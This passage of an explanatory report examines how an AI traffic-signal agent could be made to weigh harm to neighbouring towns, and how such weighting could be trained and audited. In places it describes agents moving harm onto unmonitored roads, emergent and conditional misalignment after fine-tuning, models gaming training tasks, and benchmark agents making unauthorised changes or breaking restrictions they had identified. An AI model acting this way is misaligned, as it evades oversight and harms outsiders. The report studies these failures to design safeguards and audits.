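| α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
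|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the coefficient α₂ is near zero, the first agent leaves with the key and the second never finishes. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first. This lowers the first agent's score by 8 points and raises the second's by 8, so their combined score stays the same.

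In this test, an agent that cares even slightly about the other agent achieves the whole joint gain, and the exact coefficient hardly matters over a wide range. That is encouraging for a council that can't agree on *w*, but the gain is so large because the designers made the key essential and easy to return. The signal plans have no such gap between benefit and effort, so the best plan changes at *w* = 2/13 and again at *w* = 2/3.

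Too much care can also be wasteful. In another version of the workshop, the agents take turns, and if the first agent's coefficient is high enough, it carries extra materials to the factory for the next one. This takes at least as much effort as the next agent would have needed to fetch them.

### Where the town line enters the formulas

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives a general formula that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility:

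*d* = Σ *w*ₓ · *f*(*V*ₓ(*s*′) − *V*ₓ(*s*))

In their methods, *x* runs over states or goals of the agent. If it runs over groups of people instead, *V*ₓ is how well group *x* is doing, *w*ₓ is that group's weight, and *f* determines whether gains count as well as losses. A jurisdiction can then enter the formula in three places.

The penalty depends on how the state is described. If the description covers only the town, plans A and C look the same outside it, and no weight can distinguish them. The penalty also depends on the list of value functions, which might include the next town's residents but leave out lorry drivers passing through. Finally, it depends on the coefficient, which plays the same role as *w*.

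The coefficient can be misleading in the average version, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If the council sets α₂ at one half and lists ten neighbouring towns with equal probability, each town has a weight of only 0.05. If all of plan A's 1,400 hours fall on one of them, plan A scores 930 and wins easily. With a separate coefficient of one half for each town, the agent would choose plan B.

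Most of Alamdari and colleagues' formulas take other people into account only when the agent finishes its task, and a signal agent never finishes. For a job without an end, the version that takes others into account at every step makes more sense. With the other formulas, an agent that expects a penalty at the end may also put off finishing, though Alamdari and colleagues proved that it won't if every step gives it a negative reward and it does not discount future rewards.

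### Lowering the penalty by moving the harm

An agent can reduce its penalty without reducing harm by moving the harm somewhere the formula gives it less weight. Suppose the penalty covers queues on the main road, which has sensors, but not on the country lanes around it. If the agent turns 400 hours of delay on the main road into 600 hours in the lanes, its penalty falls to zero while total delay rises by 200 hours. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat, because training favours whatever behaviour scores best.

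Unequal coefficients have a similar effect. If an hour of delay counts fully in an eastern neighbour and at 0.2 in a western one, the agent gains by replacing 100 hours of delay in the east with 400 in the west, which it scores as only 80. A council should therefore be wary of giving different weights to two places when traffic can easily move between them. The agent's actions can also delay harm. If its simulation covers only the next hour, a jam that forms in two hours adds nothing to its penalty.

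Lindner and colleagues describe how an impact penalty can lead an agent to replace one kind of harm with another. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It can choose a reaction that produces a lot of harmless oxygen or one that produces less waste, most of it toxic. The toxic reaction incurs the smaller penalty. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, does not help, because the agent shuts the plant if λ is high and still chooses the toxic reaction if it is lower. Somebody has to specify how bad each substance is, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

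### Difficulties that remain

Lindner and colleagues point out that designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lowering it can take the agent straight from inaction to harm. If plan A were the signal agent's only alternative to the present timings, the agent would keep those timings at any outside weight above 5/7 and adopt plan A at any weight below that, causing all 1,400 hours of delay.

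Traffic is also sensitive to small changes. Holding one car for ten seconds alters which cars meet at the next junction, and an hour later hundreds of cars may be in different places, though drivers are no worse off on average. A penalty on every difference would discourage the agent from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two exact futures. The signal agent could, for example, compare average queues over many simulated days.

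Counting other people's values is difficult because, as Alamdari and colleagues note, different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If one neighbour's value function measures delay in minutes and another's in hours, equal coefficients give the first neighbour's delays sixty times as much weight.

The agent also has to know who the outsiders are. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the list of value functions can come from observation, simulation or asking people, but they did not try to build a realistic one. Anyone missing from the list has a weight of zero, whatever coefficient the council chose. In the worst-case version, a far-fetched value function can decide the outcome even if its probability is one in a million.

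Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could also treat a high penalty as a sign that it should ask its designer for guidance. A council could use this for escalation, since the agent would not need exactly the right coefficient to notice that plan A changes a great deal in the neighboring jurisdiction.

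## How a chosen scope could be trained

A council that has chosen a weight, a limit or a duty to report must still make the agent act on it. It could build the choice into the score the agent maximises, give the agent readings from across the town line, or have a developer *fine-tune* a language model (train it further on chosen examples).

| Method | What somebody has to know | Position it carries out | Evidence so far |
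|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the agent for outside harm | What would have happened on both sides without the agent's action | Counting outside harms | Simulated wildfires and games |
| Maximise local benefit under a limit | Outside harm and the limit, but no weight | A fixed limit | A proof, and calculations from people's recorded choices |
| Share queue lengths across the line | Queues and turning shares on both sides | Counting queues equally | A proof, simulations and a few field trials |
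| Train a language model on rules and paired cases | The right answer to many cases | Any of the four | Experiments on other subjects |

### A price on outside harm

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou described how the state can correct for harm to outsiders. When a landowner preserves game and the rabbits overrun the next estate, the two neighbours have no contract they can adjust, whereas a landlord and tenant do. The state can instead tax the harmful activity, or pay a bounty for one that benefits others.

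Suppose the signal agent's score falls by one for every hour outsiders lose and rises by one for every hour they save. Plan A then scores 1,000 − 1,400 = −400, plan B 700 and plan C 800. This adjustment is equivalent to the outside weight *w*, and deducting the full harm sets *w* at 1.

A *difference reward* produces the same numbers by comparing two totals. It is total welfare, *G*, minus what total welfare would have been without the agent's action:

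*D*ᵢ = *G*(all actions) − *G*(all actions, with agent *i*'s replaced by a default)

Suppose drivers in both towns lose 10,000 hours in a normal week under the present timings, which serve as the default. They lose 10,400 under plan A, 9,300 under B and 9,200 under C, so the rewards are again −400, 700 and 800.

Rewarding the agent for the total alone would favour the same plan, but the agent would find that plan harder to learn. If a storm adds 5,000 hours of delay in a week when the agent runs plan C, the total rises to 14,200, and C looks worse than A did in calm weather. The difference reward for C is still 800, as long as the storm adds the same delay under every plan.

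*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains that such rewards are useful because an agent cannot raise its own reward by a change that lowers the total, so agents pursuing their own rewards do not create a tragedy of the commons.

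The default must be chosen carefully, as *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns. In a single decision, the default cannot change how plans rank, because it subtracts the same number from every plan's score. But in a series of decisions, the agent can influence what the default would lead to. Suppose it prevents a jam at eight o'clock and another at nine, saving drivers 10 hours each time, for a total reward of 20. If it instead does nothing at eight, drivers lose 10 hours and the jam grows, so they would lose another 100 if it also did nothing at nine. By clearing the jam at nine, the agent limits the second loss to 40 hours and earns a reward of 60. Its reward has tripled, although drivers have lost 50 hours instead of none. Comparing the whole morning with and without the agent removes the incentive to let the jam grow.

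Such comparisons require a simulator that can rerun the same events. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents one in which eight ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire. It can return to any moment and repeat a step without one agent's work, keeping the random events the same. The burn score reflects how long the land burned. It averaged 20.9% with difference rewards and 26.6% when all the agents shared one team reward. Difference rewards also did better than rewarding each agent for its own work beside the fire, in all eight paired runs.

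Without such a simulator, a program has to learn to estimate each agent's contribution. Moghaddasi examined four such programs, which predicted the team's result well but overstated the effects of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. A signal agent that overstated every effect ninefold would still rank its plans correctly. But it would estimate plan B's outside harm at 900 hours instead of 100, and so wrongly reject the plan under a 150-hour limit.

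A central authority could also learn what to charge. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) added a "tax planner" that sees the whole environment and every agent's action, and adjusts taxes and subsidies to raise the agents' combined reward. In two simulated games, it achieved higher combined rewards than existing methods. To use this approach, the two towns would need a joint authority, or one company that supplies both agents and can see both sets of data.

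Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the gap between the best possible total and the total its action produces. That gap is 1,200 hours for plan A, 100 for B and zero for C. The gap already includes residents' hours, so subtracting it from the town's own savings would count residents twice. Plans A, B and C would then score −200, 700 and 600, and the agent would choose B.

### A limit that sets its own weight

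A designer can build in a harm limit by training the agent to maximise the town's benefit while keeping average outside harm below the limit. The usual method uses a *multiplier*, which works like an outside weight except that the training process adjusts it. The multiplier starts at zero, rises after a week in which outside harm exceeds the limit, and falls after a week in which harm is below the limit, though never below zero.

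Suppose the limit is 150 hours a week and the multiplier moves by 0.0001 for each hour above or below it. In the first week the agent picks plan A and exceeds the limit by 1,250 hours, which raises the multiplier to 0.125. That is still below 2/13, so the agent picks A again and the multiplier reaches 0.25. Plan B now scores best and leaves 50 hours to spare, so the multiplier falls by 0.005 a week until A scores best again. The agent settles into a cycle of one week of A and 25 weeks of B, and outsiders lose exactly 150 hours a week on average.

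| Average weekly limit | Best mix of plans | Hours saved in town | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | A every week | 1,000 | 0 |
| 150 | A one week in 26, otherwise B | 808 | 2/13 |
| 50 | C one week in 6, otherwise B | 767 | 2/3 |

A limit of 1,500 does not bind, because even plan A stays within it, so the agent acts as though *w* were zero. When a limit does bind, the multiplier is the number of hours residents would gain if the council allowed one more hour of outside harm. The multiplier also rises if plan A saves residents more hours. If plan A saved 3,000 hours, the multiplier under a limit of 150 would rise to 1.5, whereas an agent with a fixed weight of 1 would run plan A every week.

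Because this limit applies only to the average, preventing the occasional week of plan A takes a separate ban on it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a similar result for AI systems whose decisions affect many people. The system maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, but person *n*'s welfare, *U*ₙ, must not fall below a floor, *b*ₙ. The solution is the same as maximising the sum with weights *w*ₙ + *η*ₙ, where *η*ₙ is never negative and

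*η*ₙ · (*U*ₙ − *b*ₙ) = 0

The extra weight *η*ₙ is therefore zero for anyone above their floor. An outsider whose ordinary weight is zero could still get extra weight when a plan would otherwise push them below their floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrated this with the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. They calculated the results without training a chatbot. Without floors, some people did worse than if the system had chosen at random. The floors prevented that, but raising them lowered average welfare, because protecting a small number of people left everyone else worse off.

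Choosing among the three plans at random would be a poor baseline for the signal agent, because outsiders would already lose 433 hours a week on average. The method also requires knowing the preferences of everyone it protects, and it assumes that a fixed list of features captures what they care about.

### Sharing queue lengths across the line

Pigou thought that builders acting alone could not be expected to produce a well-planned town, any more than a different artist painting each square inch could be expected to produce a good picture. Traffic signals are a partial exception. In 2013 Pravin Varaiya adapted a method for radio networks into *max-pressure control*. Each junction's controller sets its signals independently, but it compares the queues on its own approaches with those on the roads its cars will enter next.

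*A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* describes how the controller chooses which movements through a junction get a green light. For each movement, it subtracts the queues ahead from the number of cars waiting, weighting each queue by the share of cars that will join it. It multiplies the result by the number of cars the movement can release per interval. It then adds up these products for each group of movements that would have a green light together, and gives the green to the group with the highest total, or *pressure*.

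Suppose a junction at the town line can release either cars waiting to enter the town or cars waiting to leave it.

| | Entering the town | Leaving the town |
|---|---|---|
| Cars waiting | 30 | 18 |
| Queue ahead | 10 (half join a queue of 12, half a queue of 8) | 16 |
| Difference | 20 | 2 |
| Cars released per interval | 10 | 15 |
| Pressure | 200 | 30 |

The entering cars get the green light. But if the agent's detectors stop at the town line, it misses the 30 cars waiting outside and the queue of 16 on the neighbour's road, so the pressures become −100 and 270. The agent then holds the entering cars and sends its own onto a road that is already busy. Adding the neighbour's two readings reverses the decision without changing the agent's formula. The formula counts a waiting car the same on either side of the line, and nobody has to estimate the total outside harm.

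Varaiya also proved that max-pressure control, without forecasting demand, keeps the long-run average number of queuing cars finite for any feasible level of traffic. A level is *feasible* if some schedule of green lights would, on average, serve every movement faster than cars arrive. *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) independently proved a similar stability theorem.

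The proof uses the sum of the squares of the queue lengths. Moving one car from a queue of 30 to a queue of 10 lowers that sum by 38, while moving one from a queue of 18 to a queue of 16 lowers it by only 2. The controller favours large differences, which makes the sum fall on average whenever queues are long, so the queues cannot keep growing.

The theorem assumes, unrealistically, that cars join the next queue instantly, queues take up no space, every turning movement has its own queue, and the share of drivers making each turn never changes. It also requires every junction to follow the method, so the neighbouring town would have to adopt it too. A queue with a finite average length can still be very long, and most of it could be outside the town.

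A later version accounts for limited road space inside the network but still assumes unlimited room on the roads leading into it. If the network ends at the town line, those roads are in the neighbouring town, and the theorem gives no useful upper limit on the queues there. The two towns would do better to treat their signals as one network.

Most tests have been simulations. In one field trial, a version that compared travel times instead of queues cut travel time by 4% relative to well-tuned fixed timings. A related controller generally reduced delays at seven junctions in India and Indonesia, but it ignored congestion downstream, so its use there did not test the comparison that would protect a neighbour.

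### Written rules and paired cases

A developer can give a language model its scope in words, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do with their general rules on third parties. Training on examples could make the model more reliable, but the model might learn the wrong feature of them. If every harmful plan in the examples involved lorries, it might learn to object to lorries rather than to the harm.

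One proposed remedy is to use paired cases, which are identical except for which side of the boundary the harm falls on. Suppose one plan saves residents 100 hours but takes 140 hours from other people, and another saves residents 1,000 hours but takes 400. If those other people are also residents, the agent should reject the first plan and adopt the second. If they are outsiders, the right answers depend on the council's position.

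| Position | Saves 100, costs outsiders 140 | Saves 1,000, costs outsiders 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave outside harm to others | Adopt | Adopt |
| Limit of 150 hours | Adopt | Reject |
| Equal weight | Reject | Adopt |
| Report anything above 50 hours | Report | Report |

Two pairs are enough to tell these positions apart, but teaching a model one of the positions would take many more, with different places, services and kinds of harm. The main evidence on how such training could go wrong comes from models trained on other subjects.

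In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly far outside that task.

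Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, ran an experiment that resembles training an agent to accept harm on one side of a boundary. They wrote recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions. But when the questions mentioned the sea, 4.3% of its answers about making quick money in the maritime industry were harmful, as were 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip.

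A model trained to accept harm beyond the town line might similarly pass every test that takes place inside the town, then treat outsiders badly in matters unrelated to traffic. The comparison is imperfect, because poisoning a recipe is malicious, while leaving a neighbour's delay to their own council can be reasonable. Stating a reason in the training data seems to help. In the original experiments, models did not become broadly misaligned when users in the data asked for the insecure code for teaching. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, did misbehave when test questions repeated cues from it, such as an educational purpose.

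Training data can also have this effect without looking harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it to the left. On open questions about social groups, 28% of the right-trained model's answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's. A few hundred polite examples of putting residents first might likewise change how a model treats foreigners or migrants, though Graham and colleagues did not test that.

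Researchers disagree about how common and how robust the effect is. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the spread of bad behaviour from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The two newest models scored lowest, but the training method may have changed only part of the model that scored 0.001. The highest-scoring model had also become less capable, which may explain some of its bad answers.

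*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier often avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to fix the misalignment almost at once.

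*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) reports that, across 12 combinations of model and dataset, models behaved worst on the questions that most resembled their training data. The average rank correlation between a question's distance from the data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73. If that holds for a signal agent trained to disregard the next town, the risk of damage is greatest in similar decisions, such as parking and bus routes, which a council might well give to the same agent.

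How widely a trained habit spreads also depends on the instructions a model sees during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models under 15 different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Habits learned under a generic prompt, such as one describing a helpful assistant, tended to spread to other prompts, while habits learned under prompts that moved the model further from its usual character tended to stay confined to those prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in another. In the same study, a penalty for drifting from a reference character cut the rate at which models gamed their training tasks from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%, and the models still became more accurate.

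These results favour teaching concern for outsiders under ordinary prompts, where it is likely to spread, and putting a narrow mandate in a written instruction. If a developer trains a model to leave outside harm to others, the examples should specify who protects the outsiders and include cases where nobody does and the right answer changes. The model may then learn why the boundary exists as well as where it is. A council could also avoid much of the risk by letting an ordinary optimiser with an explicit weight or limit choose the signal plan, and using the language model only to write the reports.

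## How a chosen scope could be audited

Suppose the company behind the town's signal agent says it trained the agent to count an outsider's hour as half a resident's. To check this, an auditor can give the agent test cases and see which plans it picks. Once the agent is running, the auditor can also measure traffic on both sides of the town line, which may reveal harms that the test cases didn't cover.

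### Moving the line and nothing else

Paired cases can test an agent as well as train it, as long as the agent has not seen them before. In each pair, the auditor keeps the plan and its effects fixed and changes only whether the people who lose time are inside or outside the mandate, for example by drawing the town line one street further east. If the agent rejects a plan that saves 100 hours and loses 140 when the queue is inside the line, but adopts it when the queue is outside, the boundary probably changed its decision.

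Language models sometimes change their answers for trivial reasons, so the auditor also needs pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a street name. If the answer changes in 6% of those pairs and in 30% of the boundary pairs, the boundary accounts for roughly 24 of the 30 percentage points. Swapping the two towns' names would show whether the agent favours one particular town instead of whichever town it serves.

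Many pairs of cases don't help an auditor determine the weight, *w*, that an agent gives to harms outside its jurisdiction. If a plan saves some people 1,000 hours and takes 140 from others, the agent will adopt it whether the loss falls inside or outside the jurisdiction, and whether *w* is 0 or 1. The auditor needs cases where different weights lead to different choices.

### From choices to a weight

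The town's three plans are such a case. Choosing plan B over plan A implies *w* is above 2/13, and choosing B over C implies it is below 2/3. An agent that picks B therefore has *w* between 0.15 and 0.67.

Further questions narrow the range. The auditor could offer a plan that saves the town 40 hours but makes outsiders lose 100, with the present timings as the alternative. An agent adopts that plan only if *w* is below 0.4. Each well-chosen question halves the range, so five would narrow it to a width of about 0.016.

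This assumes that the agent gives outside harms and outside benefits the same weight. An agent that counts outside harms in full and ignores outside benefits also picks B. To detect such an agent, the auditor should use some plans that only harm outsiders and others that only help them.

Real agents may also answer the same question differently on different days. A common way to allow for this is to let the probability of adopting a plan rise smoothly with its score:

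P(adopt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*b* − *wh*)))

Here *b* is the hours saved in town, *h* is the hours lost outside, and *k* is how consistently the agent follows its score. When the score is zero, the agent adopts the plan half the time. In the invented results below, outsiders lose 100 hours under every plan, and the auditor offers the agent each plan 100 times.

| Hours saved in town | Times adopted, out of 100 |
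|---|---|
| 20 | 8 |
| 30 | 18 |
| 40 | 38 |
| 50 | 62 |
| 60 | 82 |
| 70 | 92 |

The agent reaches 50% at about 45 hours, so *w* is about 0.45. If the 600 answers are independent, the estimate should be within about 0.02 of the true value.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to financial risk. It fits one number for a model's risk aversion and another for how sharply its choices respond to the value of each option. For open models, it first removes any bias caused by an option's position in the question.

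Some departures from the highest score are systematic. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) also allows for agents that look only one step ahead, discount later effects or repeat their last action. Because queues take time to build, a signal agent that gives weight to outsiders but looks only ten minutes ahead could appear to have a very low *w*.

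### Telling a weight from a limit

An auditor who tries only a few plans may mistake an agent's limit on harm for a weight on harm. Plans with large local benefits can reveal the difference, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a weighted harm but can't justify exceeding a limit.

| Saved in town | Lost outside | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 5 | Limit of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
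| 150 | 200 | Adopt | Reject | Reject |
| 10,000 | 200 | Adopt | Adopt | Reject |

The last row matters most, because a very high weight looks like a limit until the benefit is large enough to outweigh the harm. The auditor should also vary the outside harm in small steps. An agent with a limit of 150 hours will switch its decision between 149 and 151 hours whatever the benefit, while an agent with a weight will switch at a level of harm that depends on the benefit.

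An auditor cannot identify every kind of limit from the agent's choices alone. If the developer trained the agent to keep its *average* outside harm below a ceiling and then stopped training it, the finished agent behaves exactly like one with a fixed weight. The auditor would need the training records to find out that the council had asked for a ceiling, and to check whether the agent still stays below it now that traffic has changed.

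### What choices about lives reveal

Researchers have already inferred weights of this kind from language models' choices, with lives in place of hours. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders. They then gave each outcome *x* an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

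Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ converts a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 1 gives 84%.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the value a model placed on *N* lives in each country. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life is then worth ten American lives, since ln 10 is about 2.3. They reported roughly that rate for GPT-4o, which means it gave an American life about 0.1 times the weight of a Japanese one. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly, so an auditor who only asked could miss it.

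Forcing the model to choose may have produced much of this ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o on the same countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. But those questions set one life against one life, so they don't show how the model would trade one life against ten. Like the four-point scale, a signal agent's decisions have no neutral option, because somebody has to wait at the red light.

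The wording of the questions also affects the result. The original questions left out that choosing one group meant letting the other die, so a model could interpret them as asking which piece of news it preferred. In a rerun on GPT-4o, the original wording gave 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life, while wording that spelled out who would die gave 1.7. The direction of the preference stayed the same, but an auditor also needs its size to tell whether *w* is 0.2 or 0.6.

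Even a consistent ranking may not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings that predicted about 94% of seven models' choices on held-out questions. They then had the models compete on writing and translation tasks, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. The models could have done better work, because when they were urged to try hard, the judges preferred the result in 76.8% of comparisons. On a different kind of task, however, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence at a job that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money.

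Abels and colleagues found that preferences estimated from standard questionnaires did not consistently predict how AI models played three games where private gain conflicts with the good of the group. However, a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. An auditor should therefore estimate *w* from the plans the agent runs in a traffic simulator. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) followed a similar principle in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where they made 20 language models carry out the tasks the models had chosen.

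### Tests of agents at work

Most current tests of agents' side effects don't measure how much outsiders lose. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program compares that list with everything the agent changed, and separately checks whether the agent met the goal. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's complaint, and some agents also add a comment to a linked internal ticket.

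Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The 12.8% includes runs on 45 ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask a question but the program counted the goal as met whatever the agent did. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

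SABench measures breaches of authority, and its designers say it does not measure harm. An extra comment on an internal ticket counts as a failure even if it helps everyone. Plan A would pass if the council had authorised it, despite the 1,400 hours lost next door. SABench does count unauthorised changes that people outside the workspace could see, which occurred in 7.6% of runs. This is its closest measure of harm to outsiders, but someone can see a stray email without losing anything because of it.

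*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It contains 110 ordinary requests for agents in nine simulated workplaces and lists the actions that would be harmful in each case. For example, a manager might ask the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent must keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. The employee harmed by the disclosure would be an outsider.

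The table shows how often each model avoided every listed harm in all five attempts at a task.

| Model | Tasks safe on all five attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |

These figures do not show how often agents cause harm in everyday work, because Li and colleagues selected tasks that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, and a single bad attempt out of five counts against a model. The figures also combine harm to the user, harm to other people and breaches of company rules, so nobody can calculate an outside weight from them. They are still useful to an auditor because in 41% to 50% of each model's failed tasks, the agent found the relevant restriction and then broke it, so an agent that can state its harm limit may still exceed it.

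*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether an agent negotiating with another party harms its own principal, which is the opposite of harming outsiders. An agent could pass that test by treating outsiders badly. The experiments in which helpful agents broke an absent team's service measured damage to outsiders, but they did not vary whether the victims were inside or outside a boundary.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of outside effects. Its authors had eight AI agents run competing companies in a simulated market for 500 simulated days. They then replaced one agent with a fixed set of rules and ran the market again, leaving the other seven free to adapt. The table gives the average difference each agent made compared with the rules.

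| Agent | Its own company | Its seven rivals together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$131,550 | −$221,220 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,360 | +$350,330 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks slightly better when ranked by its own company's gain, but anyone who gives rivals' losses a weight above 0.59 would prefer the fixed rules to it. These are mostly losses through prices and lost sales, which an ordinary agent can reasonably ignore, and Yan and colleagues did not count customers' gains or losses. The effects also varied widely between runs. Still, the method would suit the signal agent well. An auditor could simulate traffic with the agent and then with the present timings, and record the difference for each neighbouring town.

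### Measuring on both sides of the line

A simulation can be wrong about real drivers, so the auditor also has to measure actual traffic. An audit that stops at the town line will count the 1,000 hours plan A saves and miss the 1,400 hours of delay it adds next door. Using the neighbouring town as a comparison makes the error larger. If rain adds 300 hours of delay to each town in the week plan A starts, delay falls by 700 hours in the town and rises by 1,700 in its neighbour. The comparison would then show plan A saving 2,400 hours, when it actually added 400 across the two towns.

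| Place | Change in delay that week |
|---|---|
| The town | 700 hours less |
| The neighbouring town | 1,700 hours more |
| A similar town too far away for the queue to reach | 300 hours more |

Plan A saved the town 1,000 hours but made its neighbour lose 1,400, for a net loss of 400. An audit can find this by using the distant town to remove the effect of the rain. Comparing the town only with its neighbour would make plan A look successful, because the town did 2,400 hours better.

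A suitable distant town may be hard to find, so the auditor could instead have the agent alternate between plan A and the old timings in randomly chosen weeks, much as researchers in Bogotá randomly chose which streets got extra patrols. Both methods need traffic counters on the neighbour's roads, placed far enough out to count drivers who have changed their route.

### What China's river monitors caught

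Counters on the neighbour's roads have a further problem, which is that an agent or official who knows what the auditor measures can improve only that. The best evidence of this comes from China's rivers. Provincial leaders had little reason to clean up water that was about to flow into the next province until the central government made their promotion depend partly on cutting pollution at provincial borders. Its main target was *chemical oxygen demand*, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the pollution in a sample of water.

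Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, found that pollution at provincial borders fell by the measures the government had targeted. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect outsiders, because leaders with almost no reason to care about people downstream began to protect them once somebody measured the harm at the boundary and attached consequences to it. But heavy metal concentrations, which the government had not targeted, did not fall.

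The location of the monitors also mattered. A station registers only pollution that enters the river upstream of it, so a factory just downstream does not affect its readings. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories on either side of the stations. Polluting factories just upstream released over 57% less chemical oxygen demand than those just downstream, and their productivity was over 24% lower. The productivity gap appeared only after the government tied officials' promotions to the readings, and it came mainly from cities whose leaders had strong career incentives.

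The 57% is a difference between neighbouring factories, so it does not measure the fall in total pollution. If officials also went easier on factories below the stations, part of the gap would come from extra pollution there. The auditor who compared the town with its neighbour faced the same difficulty.

Performance improved where officials measured it, but often not elsewhere. A signal agent could likewise move its queue to a road without a counter. The auditor can make this harder by also measuring things like bus delays and waits at pedestrian crossings, and by moving the counters. Suppose there are 40 roads outside the town and the auditor places four portable counters at random each week. If the agent keeps pushing traffic onto one of those roads, the auditor has a 65% chance of counting cars there within ten weeks and over 99% within a year. Moving the counters works only if the agent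 cannot find out where they are.

### Records and access

An auditor can use test cases to measure how the agent weighs a known harm, but in operation the agent has to forecast the harm first. Suppose its code sets *w* to 1, but it forecasts every outside effect at a tenth of its true size. It will then choose the same plans as an agent with accurate forecasts and a weight of 0.1, so here it will choose plan A. An auditor who read only the code would conclude that the agent treats everyone equally.

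The agent should keep a record of each plan it considered, the effects it forecast inside and outside its jurisdiction, the plan it chose, and the weight or limit in force at the time. The auditor can then compare the forecasts with what happened. If the agent's forecasts of harm are right on average for the town but consistently too low for the neighbour, something is wrong even if every choice followed the stated rule.

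Such records also help establish who is responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that misreads a seller's page and repeats a bad order forty times before anyone looks. The page, the model, the permission to order and the slow review all contributed to the harm, some of which falls on people who had no part in authorizing the agent. Without a record linking each decision to the action that followed, a court could not divide the blame among those who contributed.

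Besides the records, the auditor needs to be able to run the town's version of the agent, with the same instructions, on cases the company has not seen. A different version could give outside harms a different weight, so the auditor should repeat the tests after every update. None of this requires the company to publish the model. The auditor also needs traffic data from the neighbouring town, but the council that hired the auditor cannot order anyone to provide it.

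### Who speaks for outsiders

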